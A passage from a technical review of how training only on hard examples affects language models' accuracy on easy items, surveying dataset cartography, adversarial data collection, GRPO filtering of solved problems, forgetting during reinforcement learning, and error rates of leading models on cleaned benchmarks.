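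They tested each copy on WinoGrande's validation items (in-distribution) and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar questions (out-of-distribution). The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training data | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
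| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4 | 83.9 |

With only a third of the data for training, easy examples gave the worst results, below even a random sample. The most ambiguous third nearly matched the full dataset on one test and beat it by 1.6 points on the other, older test. That lead is weak evidence on its own, because the older test has only 424 questions and 1.6 points is about seven of them. But the ambiguous third also beat the full data on the outside tests for the other three datasets, by 1.7 to 2.2 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

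Oddly, the models did worse on questions from their own dataset than on outside ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues attribute this to AFLite, the filtering algorithm, which had removed predictable items from WinoGrande's official test data. The in-distribution score therefore mostly measures performance on hard questions, and neither column of the table gives a separate score for easy ones.

The results on SNLI, a test of how two sentences are related, are more informative about easy items. SNLI's test questions come from the same source as its training examples, most of which were easy to learn. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of the examples scored 92.2% on the test questions, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on all the data and 91.3% for one trained on a random third. Much worse performance on easy items would have lowered that score, but gains on harder questions could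 have hidden a loss of a point or so.

### When easy examples are missing

Swayamdipta and colleagues then shrank the ambiguous set. The model still learned well when the set contained at least 25% of WinoGrande's training data, but it performed at chance with 17% or less, even after they restarted training from new random settings. With random samples, training failed only when they were down to 1% of the data.

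Replacing a tenth of the 17% set with easy-to-learn examples was enough to make training work again. The resulting model beat the one trained on the random sample on WinoGrande's own items, but only matched it or did worse on the outside test. With too many easy examples, both scores fell. Some easy examples can therefore stabilise training even when they add little to accuracy.

Easiness may not be what repaired the training. The most ambiguous examples may resemble one another, so swapping in easy ones may have helped by making the set more varied. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) give some support to the variety explanation in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They extended cartography to language models that write their answers, replacing the probability of a label with the average probability of the words in the correct answer.

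One of their experiments fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on parts of a collection of 50,000 varied instructions and answers. Training on the 1% of examples with the highest variability gave a score of 7.5% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, while training on a random 1% gave 47.4%. The collapse resembles the one from 2020. But the 1% with the lowest confidence, which also leaves out the easy examples, gave 45.2%. With 5% of the data, the most variable examples did slightly better than random ones. Even training on the most variable 1% did no harm on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the model may have stopped writing out its answers properly without losing the underlying ability.

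Pandia and colleagues argue that coverage matters more than difficulty. They clustered examples by the model's internal representations and measured how far each selected set departed from the cluster proportions in the full data. Models trained on sets that departed further were less accurate on three question-answering datasets, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. Set size may explain part of this link, since a smaller set covers less of the data and also gives the model less to learn from, and the researchers don't claim the link is causal. Taking the hardest example from each cluster gave no improvement over taking a random one.

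In the same study, five ways of choosing difficult examples often did no better than random choice. With current models, a developer may therefore gain little by dropping easy training examples. Cartography selects training data and doesn't change what benchmarks contain, so a developer can train on plenty of easy examples and still face a test that has none.

### Wrong labels among the hard examples

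Faulty answer keys accumulate in filtered test sets, and Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether wrong labels also collect in the hard-to-learn region. They flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, choosing easy ones that were probably labelled correctly, and retrained the model. Its confidence on the flipped examples fell. A simple classifier given only each example's confidence then separated the flipped examples from the untouched ones perfectly.

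When they ran this classifier on the original data, it flagged only 31 of the 40,000 WinoGrande examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels, and judged 67% of the flagged examples and 13% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to answer. If those rates held for the whole dataset, about 5,000 examples would be doubtful, and the classifier would have found about 20 of them. A low confidence score is therefore good evidence of a problem, though an ordinary score does little to show that the label is right.

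Wrong labels may explain why hard-to-learn examples help in some studies and not in others. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the SNLI experiment with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa. Training on the hardest-to-learn third of the examples gave an accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 82.9% for the easiest third and 88.9% for the most ambiguous. They suspected that mislabelled examples caused the low score. This was a small student project, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the hardest third scored far below the other two. In the earlier experiment with RoBERTa-large, the hardest third of SNLI gave 91.8%.

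### Difficulty as usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure a dataset's difficulty by its V-usable information, which is the amount of information in the input that a given family of models, V, can use to predict the label. The more there is, the easier the dataset is for those models. An encrypted film review, for example, still contains all the information about whether the critic liked the film, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use that information.

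To measure it for a single example, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, one on the real inputs and one on blanks. The copy that sees only blanks can learn no more than how common each label is. The example's pointwise V-information (PVI) is

PVI = log₂(probability of the correct label given the input) − log₂(probability of the correct label given a blank).

With three equally common labels, the blank copy gives each a probability of one third. If the other copy gives the correct label 0.97, the PVI is about 1.5 bits, so the example is easy. If it gives the correct label only 0.05, the PVI is about −2.7 bits, and the model would have predicted better without the input. The average PVI over a dataset is its V-usable information. In the three datasets that Ethayarajh and colleagues examined, models began to answer wrongly when the PVI fell to about 0.5 bits.

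Unlike the cartography measures, PVI can be calculated directly for items that the model didn't train on, so it can be used to sort a test by difficulty. The result still depends on the model. PVI scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On CoLA, the items that are easy for one model would therefore be a rather poor guide to which items are easy for another.

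### Questions written to fool a model

Developers can also pay people to write hard examples instead of selecting them from existing data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some wrote normally, and others earned a bonus for each question that a model answered wrongly. All workers saw the same passages, so differences between the groups' questions came from the attempt to fool the model.

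The researchers then trained BERT, an earlier language model, on 11,300 questions of each kind. They scored it by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the key. These are the results on questions that people had written normally.

| Training questions | Exact match | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 68.6 | 0.5 |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 62.4 | 4.5 |
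| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 47.5 | 10.0 |

Keeping only the questions that fooled the model hurt performance much more than asking people to try to fool it. It also made results vary widely between runs, which is consistent with the idea that easier examples stabilise training. RoBERTa was affected less. Its score fell from 74.4 to 67.9, and its results varied little between runs. It also gained 6.3 points on questions that had fooled BERT, so there was a trade-off for that model.

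A test made of normally written questions favours models trained on such questions, so other datasets are a fairer check. BERT did significantly better with normal training questions on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. The main exception was DROP, whose makers had also collected questions that fool a model. Normally written questions aren't all easy, though, since a BERT model trained only on older data had answered about a third of them correctly.

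Questions about dates were rarer among those that fooled BERT. In a set of 1,130 normally written questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 among those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them. Hard examples did little harm to a skill as long as the training mix also included ordinary examples of it. With the 23,100 older questions added to the mix, BERT scored 72.2 on questions of that older kind, compared with 73.3 when it trained on the older questions alone.

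Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when data collection continues for much longer. Workers wrote statements about ten passages for a task in which a model predicts whether each statement follows from its passage. Three separate groups wrote for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

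Normal writing produced the best model for the first four rounds, but by the end, data from the group writing against the retrained model was ahead. On a test that experts wrote without trying to fool any model, training on that group's data led to 26% fewer errors than training on normal data. The best model scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for normal data, while people scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples were also more varied, perhaps because a trick stops working once the model has learned it.

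These results conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues kept every statement whose label passed a check, including those the model had classified correctly, so their training data still contained easier examples. Their model had also trained on three large ordinary datasets beforehand. On new passages from one of those, MultiNLI, it did about as well after the 20 rounds of adversarial training as before.

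### Newer models and separate scores for easy items

RoBERTa and BERT are small by current standards, and in these experiments they only chose a label or marked a passage of text. Current models write out their reasoning, and developers do train them on hard problems alone. According to *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two recipes from 2025, LIMO and s1, discard problems the starting model can already solve. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) describes later work that uses a language model to rate each problem's difficulty and keeps only the hardest.

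Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, directly tested how such training affects performance on easy items. They estimated the difficulty of the questions in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models, using the one-parameter model from item response theory. They split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

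Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. After training on the hardest questions, models often showed no improvement on easy ones, and on BBH they did worse than before any fine-tuning. Gains from training on the easiest questions didn't reliably carry over to hard ones either. Kordi and colleagues conclude that a good score on a hard test such as Humanity's Last Exam doesn't show that a model does well on easy questions.

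This is evidence that training only on hard items can lower accuracy on easy ones, but difficulty may not be the only cause. The training groups were small, from about 75 to 1,200 questions. Models can evidently also lose accuracy by copying an unhelpful style of answer. Every model got worse when fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, so the researchers substituted correct solutions that models had written. The groups also reflect difficulty for models rather than for people, and a third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving ended up in the hardest group.

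Liu and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly by generating arithmetic word problems with a set number of operations. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with two to eight operations, then fine-tuned copies of it, each on problems of a single difficulty. Copies fine-tuned on too few very hard problems got worse at every level, including the easy problems from the first round of training. These copies had fitted their fine-tuning problems, so Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting. With 50 test problems at each level, the experiment could detect only fairly large losses. Still, it comes closer than the cartography studies to showing that models get worse at easy items.

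Hard-only training doesn't always have this effect. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation model trained to use required technical terms had 78.7% accuracy on those terms with only easy training examples and 89.9% with the same number of hard ones. A general measure of translation quality was also slightly lower with the all-easy set than with any mix that included hard examples. The reported scores show no general decline, but they don't separate easy sentences from hard ones.

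Dataset size and model size help explain the different results. Liu and colleagues found that the best difficulty for training rises as the dataset grows and as the starting model gets stronger. On one large set of mathematics problems, removing the hardest tenth helped when they trained on a small sample, while removing the easiest tenth helped when they trained on a large one. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Solutions close to what a model would already write gave quicker and steadier gains, especially in small models, but less familiar solutions became more useful to larger models that trained for longer. A leading developer has far larger models and more data than any of these researchers, so their experiments may overstate how much training on hard examples would lower its models' scores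 on easy items.

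## Reinforcement learning on hard problems and the loss of solved ones

Developers now train models on mathematics and code largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With the usual algorithm, the model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt, so developers often leave such problems out. Harder problems then account for nearly all of the change in the model, and several research groups have measured how this affects performance on the easy ones.

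### How training scores a group of attempts

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker gives every attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it:

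advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model gets seven of eight attempts right. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. Training makes the seven right answers a little more likely and the wrong one much less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then adds nothing to the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters.

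| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Sum of the advantages, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 8 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of attempts that are correct. That is the square root of item information in the one-parameter item response model, so GRPO and adaptive tests both make little use of problems that the AI model nearly always solves.

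If the model solves a problem 97% of the time, all eight attempts will be right in 78% of groups, and those groups will produce no update. In the other 22%, wrong attempts have a large negative advantage, so GRPO strongly corrects errors on easy problems as long as those problems stay in the training set.

Even when a solved problem produces a zero gradient, updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the model worse at it. GRPO's original form gives some protection by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but most of the experiments below leave that penalty out.

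### Filters that remove solved problems

Attempts at a solved problem use computing power without improving the model. DAPO, a training recipe that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this with dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of ones with both right and wrong attempts. Solved problems stay in the pool, so training can still correct the model if it gets some attempts wrong the next time a problem comes up.

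Other recipes remove easy problems before training starts. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields, including mathematics, code and questions about tables. To select them, they ran a fairly weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 16 times on each candidate problem and dropped every problem it solved at least 15 times. They also dropped problems that a stronger model never solved, and problems on which the weak model beat the strong one, because these often had wrong answer keys. For mathematics, they also removed problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time if the weak model was not far behind. The filters cut the mathematics set from about 118,000 problems to 54,000.

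If the weak model has a 97% chance of solving a problem, the rule of 15 out of 16 removes that problem 92% of the time. So the training set loses nearly all the problems that the weak model only occasionally gets wrong, and later training can't directly correct mistakes on them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that Nvidia used for models of 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. For the mathematics stage, the team first removed problems that an older model solved at least 75% of the time, which helped to cut the original set by roughly two-thirds. After each epoch, they also dropped problems that the new model had solved on every attempt or on none. Each dropped hard problem had a 10% chance of returning, and each dropped easy problem had a 1% chance, because the model might forget how to solve it. A 1% chance is too low to protect particular problems,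 though it may be enough to keep the model practicing each kind. Its inclusion also shows that Nvidia took the risk of forgetting seriously enough to design around it.

Cheng and colleagues tested their filter by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, one on all the mathematics problems and one on the harder, filtered set. These are the best accuracies each copy reached.

| Test | Field | All mathematics problems | Harder problems only | Difference |
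|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC | Mathematics | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | Code | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab | Tables | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt | Tables | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

The harder set gave better results on all three mathematics tests, including the easiest. The losses were on the easier test in each of the other two fields, HumanEval and HiTab. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its drop of 9.2 points is about 15 problems, or roughly two standard errors. HiTab's drop is about six questions and could easily be due to chance. But Cheng and colleagues saw accuracy on both tests collapse during training on the harder set, after about 100 steps for HumanEval and 150 for HiTab, which makes a real effect more likely.

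### Solved problems that slip

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tracked individual problems through training. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on 123,000 problems, selected because a smaller model had failed all four of its attempts at each one.

They call a problem mastered when all eight of the model's attempts at it are right. As training goes on, some problems enter the mastered set and others leave it, which they call correct-set turnover. Their remedy, ReMind, brings mastered problems back for review:

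1. When the model gets all eight attempts at a new problem right, the problem has a 25% chance of joining a queue.
2. On every fifth training step, problems from the front of the queue replace a tenth of the new ones in the batch.
3. The model attempts the review problems again from scratch. A problem with eight right attempts leaves the queue. One with any wrong attempt goes to the back, and if its results are mixed, they also help to update the model.

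Reviews make up only about 2% of the problems in training and add about 3% to the running time. Of 1,275 logged reviews, some of which were repeat reviews of the same problem, 269 (21%) had both right and wrong attempts.

Much of this apparent forgetting could be luck. If the model had a steady 97% chance of solving each mastered problem, about 22% of reviews would still include a wrong attempt. Problems also enter the queue just after a perfect run of eight attempts, and some of those runs are lucky. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of looking mastered, and then a 57% chance of failing its next review.

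Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one saved copy of the model, they trained it again on the same mastered problems, either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The model was more likely to get all 16 test attempts right when it practiced the problems immediately, and the gap grew with the delay. Practicing mastered problems therefore helps the model. However, the comparison can't fully distinguish between keeping the model from forgetting problems and helping it finish learning ones it had never quite mastered.

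Review also raised scores on other tests. On eight benchmarks of reasoning about images, the model averaged 57.88 before training, 60.25 after ordinary GRPO and 64.06 after GRPO with ReMind. Three more runs with ReMind averaged 64.18, but the figure for ordinary GRPO comes from a single run. ReMind also raised the average for DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, by a similar amount, from 61.02 to 64.46, so dynamic sampling doesn't provide the same benefit.

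Most of this gain doesn't seem to depend on protecting solved problems in particular. Reviewing a random selection of all the problems seen so far, solved or not, gave an average of 62.92, which is 70% of the full improvement. Reviewing a random selection of only mastered problems gave 62.40. Easy tests also contributed little to the gain. ReMind added 0.12 points to GRPO's score on MMBench, where the model already scored about 90%, compared with 9.81 on WeMath, a test of mathematics with images.

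Qin and colleagues also count the validation problems, kept aside to monitor training, that the model had solved at an earlier check but currently got wrong. Late in training, there were about 190 of these with GRPO and 155 with ReMind. This count equals the number of problems ever solved minus the number currently right. Both versions had solved about 500 problems at some point, so ReMind's lower count is another measure of its higher accuracy. The count would also grow for a model that never changed, because a problem it solves half the time will soon have been solved once and will then be counted whenever the model gets it wrong.

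### Which problems the model lost

For easy items, the most useful part of the study is its breakdown by difficulty. Qin and colleagues ran the model 64 times on each of 700 validation problems, both before training and after ordinary GRPO.

| Starting accuracy on the problem | Problems | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Share of problems with lower accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
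| 0% | 240 | 0% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Above 0 to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 24.1% |
| Above 10 to 30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| Above 30 to 50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 21.8% |
| Above 50 to 70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 16.3% |
| Above 70 to 90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% | 21.1% |
| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 12.6% |

Losses were most frequent on problems the starting model rarely solved, even though average accuracy on those problems rose greatly. The share in the last column is a crude measure, because a drop from one success in 64 to none counts the same as losing a problem the model used to solve reliably.

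After about 450 steps of training on problems that a smaller model had always failed, this model's mean accuracy on the 87 problems it had found easiest stayed near perfect. The fall of 0.3 points is about one standard error and could be chance, and a true fall of more than a point is unlikely. ReMind kept the mean at 98.1%, but accuracy fell on 12 of the 87 problems, compared with 11 under ordinary GRPO.

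### Training only on the hard part

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, did find forgetting, but only after much longer training. Primacy bias is a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They began with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), where they could control everything the model had seen.

The researchers first trained a network on images of digits, in which the i-th most common digit appeared in proportion to 1/i^1.2. The most common digit made up about 41% of the images and the rarest about 3%. People find all ten digits about equally easy, but the network had seen far fewer examples of the rare ones, so those were its hard problems. The researchers then continued training it with GRPO on the common digits, the rare digits or an even mix.

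Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, fell after training on the common digits or the even mix. Training on the rare digits raised it at first, but it later fell as the network got steadily worse at the common digits. A network that started GRPO from random weights, and so had no earlier training to lose, showed no such decline.

For the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They trained the model on all the problems, discarded those it still never solved and sorted the rest by its accuracy on them. They then trained fresh copies on problems of different difficulty. Copies trained on easy problems quickly got better at them, while copies trained on the hardest made little progress even on their own training problems. These were the pass@128 results after 512 steps.

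| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All problems | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Hard problems | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Easy problems | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |

The model trained on hard problems scored highest of the trained models on every test. It beat the starting model on two of them, though by only about one problem in 500 on MATH-500. For a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, training lowered pass@128 on MATH-500 from 91.3% to 89.1% with hard problems and to 83.4% with the full set. The researchers ran each experiment once, so small differences deserve little weight.

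They then continued the hard-only training of the Qwen model to 2,048 steps. Its pass@128 declined, and so did its average accuracy on MATH-500. But pass@128 kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved, so the decline came mainly from problems the model could solve before this training.

The losses on some of those problems must have been severe, because pass@128 barely drops when a model merely becomes unreliable. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 97% to 3%, its pass@128 on that problem only falls from practically 100% to 98%. For the same reason, the good result for hard-only training at 512 steps is almost no evidence of consistency, since the model could have become much less reliable on easy problems without visibly changing the table.

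### Findings that easy problems hold up

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does fairly little damage to what a model already knows. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B each way for 120 steps and tracked its accuracy on 1,000 validation questions. They classed a question as easy if the starting model got at least six of eight attempts right.

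Reinforcement learning mostly preserved or improved accuracy on easy and medium questions, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it on some of them. Supervised fine-tuning helped more on questions that the starting model had never solved. It trained the small model to copy solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. These were longer than the ones the small model would normally write, so the change of style may have caused some of the loss on easy and medium questions.

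Wang and colleagues give two main reasons why reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting. The model trains on its own attempts, so an old method that still works keeps appearing and earning rewards. Training also rewards any right answer, so it doesn't force the model to match a particular text. These reasons apply best when the new problems call for the old methods. They give less reason to expect the model to keep a skill that the training problems never use, such as reading a neon sign.

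Nguyen and colleagues offer evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model little. They approximated several published models by extrapolating in a straight line from their starting points, which works well only if training has made small changes to the model. They measured the error as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. The error was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. The models also differed in their training data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. As the long hard-only run went on, the approximation began to fail and the model got worse at easy problems.

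The Nemotron-Cascade models also stayed accurate on easy problems. After part of the mathematics training, accuracy on AIME problems was about 99% for the easy group, 85% for the medium and under 30% for the hard. Wang and colleagues then let the model write longer solutions, and accuracy on the hard group rose to about 40% while accuracy on the other two stayed high.

Reinforcement learning can still do considerable damage. In an earlier stage of the same project, Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write answers that people prefer, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as a word limit, fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. A later stage that rewarded following such instructions raised it to 90.4%. The drop was probably caused by the reward and not by the difficulty of the problems, since people can prefer an answer that breaks a word limit.

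Training only on easy problems isn't a safe alternative. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts. The easy questions asked for one number, such as the sodium content of a particular sample. The hard ones took several steps, such as finding the accuracy of the model with the second-longest running time. The table gives accuracy on two chart benchmarks.

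| Training data | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| 6,200 easy questions | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| 448 hard questions | 41.1 | 40.6 |

The small losses after easy training could be due to chance, but 6,200 easy questions clearly helped less than 448 hard ones. The way GRPO computes updates explains part of this. Accuracy on the easy training questions soon levelled off at around 90%. If every question had a 90% chance of a right answer, all eight answers would be right in 43% of groups of eight, and those groups would give no update. The easy and hard questions also came from different datasets, so something besides difficulty may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues report that the model trained on hard questions also improved on simple operations such as sorting and filtering, which fits the idea that hard problems give practice in easy steps.

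Liang and colleagues found no loss on easy material when they added difficult problems to an ordinary training set. They wrote new problems similar to ones a model kept failing, and kept those the model solved only some of the time, for example 25% to 75%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined set scored 93.9% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, compared with 92.0% for a version trained equally long on the original set.

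### Why the results differ

Training length explains some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues trained for 120 steps, and Qin and colleagues' main run went through its 123,000 problems about once. Nguyen and colleagues had at most 7,500 problems and used only part of them for hard-only training. At 256 problems per step, the model would see each of those problems at least 70 times in 2,048 steps. That much repetition could damage other skills even if the problems weren't especially hard. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the collapse on HumanEval in Cheng and colleagues' experiment began after about 100 steps.

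Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *DRIVE* that the mix of problems also matters. They compared three ways of training a 32-billion-parameter coding model: on about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty, on a few dozen very hard ones, and on the first set followed by the second. They tested the trained models on recent contests from two websites, LeetCode and the much harder Codeforces.

| Reinforcement learning | LeetCode | Codeforces |
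|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| Mixed problems only | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| Hard problems only | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Mixed problems, then hard ones | 65.3% | 18.2% |

Training on hard problems alone raised the score on the harder test and slightly lowered it on the easier one, the same pattern as the invented change B. With a broad first stage, both scores rose. The tests had only 32 and 33 problems, so the fall on LeetCode is less than one problem. The ten-point difference between the last two rows is about three problems, which is somewhat more convincing.

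Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on all 175 problems in the collection from which they had picked the hard ones. Although this set included easier problems, the model's LeetCode score fell to 29.6%, far below the result for hard problems alone. Other training settings differed, so the cause is uncertain, but training on a narrow set of problems can evidently lower performance, whatever their difficulty.

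Model size probably matters too, but the evidence is weak. Nguyen and colleagues saw clear forgetting in models with 3 billion parameters, while the models with 8 billion and 14 billion in the Nvidia and ReMind experiments mostly kept their ability to solve easy problems. However, these studies also differed in data, length and method, and Zhu and colleagues saw a possible small loss at 32 billion parameters.

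The studies also used different measures. Average accuracy on single attempts (pass@1) can reveal a modest decline on easy problems if there are enough of them, while pass@128 reveals only near-total losses. The most relevant measure of reliability in these studies comes from Qin and colleagues, who later rechecked problems that had passed a ReMind review. The model trained with ordinary GRPO failed at least one of 16 attempts on 15.3% of these problems, compared with 11.5% for the ReMind model. A model with a 99% chance of solving every problem on each attempt would fail at least once on about 15% of them, so even the higher figure is compatible with very good accuracy. The comparison also favours ReMind, because problems were included only if its own model had solved them.

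In the multitask model of Haupt and colleagues, M_EH is the effect that work prompted by hard items has on easy ones. These experiments suggest that whether it is negative depends on how a developer does that work. It seems to be positive or close to zero when hard problems are mixed with a broad range of others or when training is short, and it can be negative when a model trains on a few hard problems for a long time.

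### From hard training to hard tests

Like the models in the supervised experiments, these models are small by commercial standards, and they were trained mostly on problems with checkable answers in a few fields. Training on a leading developer's more varied problems should reduce the loss of solved ones, but longer training could increase it.

Training difficulty is also separate from test difficulty. A developer whose benchmarks were all easy would still have a reason to drop solved problems, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. So if a model forgets how to solve easier problems after training only on hard ones, that doesn't show that hard benchmarks caused the forgetting.

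Cheng and colleagues come closest to connecting the two. They consider aggressive filtering reasonable if the only goal is to do well on hard tests in one field, such as AIME, but warn that it may hurt performance on easier tasks in other fields. A developer who filtered aggressively and looked only at the AIME score would see a gain of about six points and miss the drop on simple coding problems.

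## How often strong models fail easy items

The training experiments mostly used small models. Outside researchers can't retrain a leading commercial model to see how training on hard problems affects it, but they can ask the finished model simple questions and count its mistakes. Published failure rates range from under 1% to over 95%, mostly because researchers chose their questions differently. Failure rates on ordinary questions roughly indicate how often a model fails in ordinary use, while rates on questions chosen to exploit a known weakness depend mainly on how well the questions target it.

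### Ordinary questions with the faults removed

Vendrow and colleagues looked at fifteen older benchmarks that many people considered solved. Good models often scored 90% to 95% on such tests, and people tended to blame faulty questions for the rest. To find out how many of the errors were real, the researchers took between 109 and 600 questions from each benchmark and cleaned them:

1. Several leading models answered every question.
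2. The researchers read each question that at least one model had got wrong.
3. They corrected the answer key if that was the only fault, and removed the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.
4. For the reading tests, they also listed the different acceptable wordings of each answer.

They call the result a platinum benchmark, on which a perfect model should score 100%.

Cleaning a set of 300 questions from GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, removed 26 and corrected one. One of the discarded questions describes ten cattle stalls and then mentions twenty. Cleaning cut the average model's errors from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K and from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of even simpler arithmetic problems. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the average only fell from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those errors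 were the models' mistakes rather than faults in the questions.

These are some of the error counts on the cleaned questions. The last column averages the error rates for five kinds of text task, including logic and reading.

| Model | GSM8K (274 questions) | Counting objects (191) | Winograd (195) | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.1% |
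| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 2.5% |
| o1-preview | 2 | 15 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Mistral Small | 19 | 18 | 39 | 11.1% |

The best model, o1, missed 13 of the 2,752 text questions, or about 0.5%. The study tested the leading models of January 2025 and found that more capable models were generally more reliable, so today's leading models would probably do better on the same questions.

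An average error rate of 1% or 2% can hide a kind of question that a model nearly always gets wrong. On a question that asked which of two events happened second, several models worked out the order correctly but then named the first event. Vendrow and colleagues wrote 100 more questions of this form, and three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) got over 85% of them wrong, although guessing would have got half of them right. The original question came from a reading test on which the median error rate was under 3%.

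The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, it correctly calculated 737 but then answered 738, reasoning that a school can't hire a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had more divisors.

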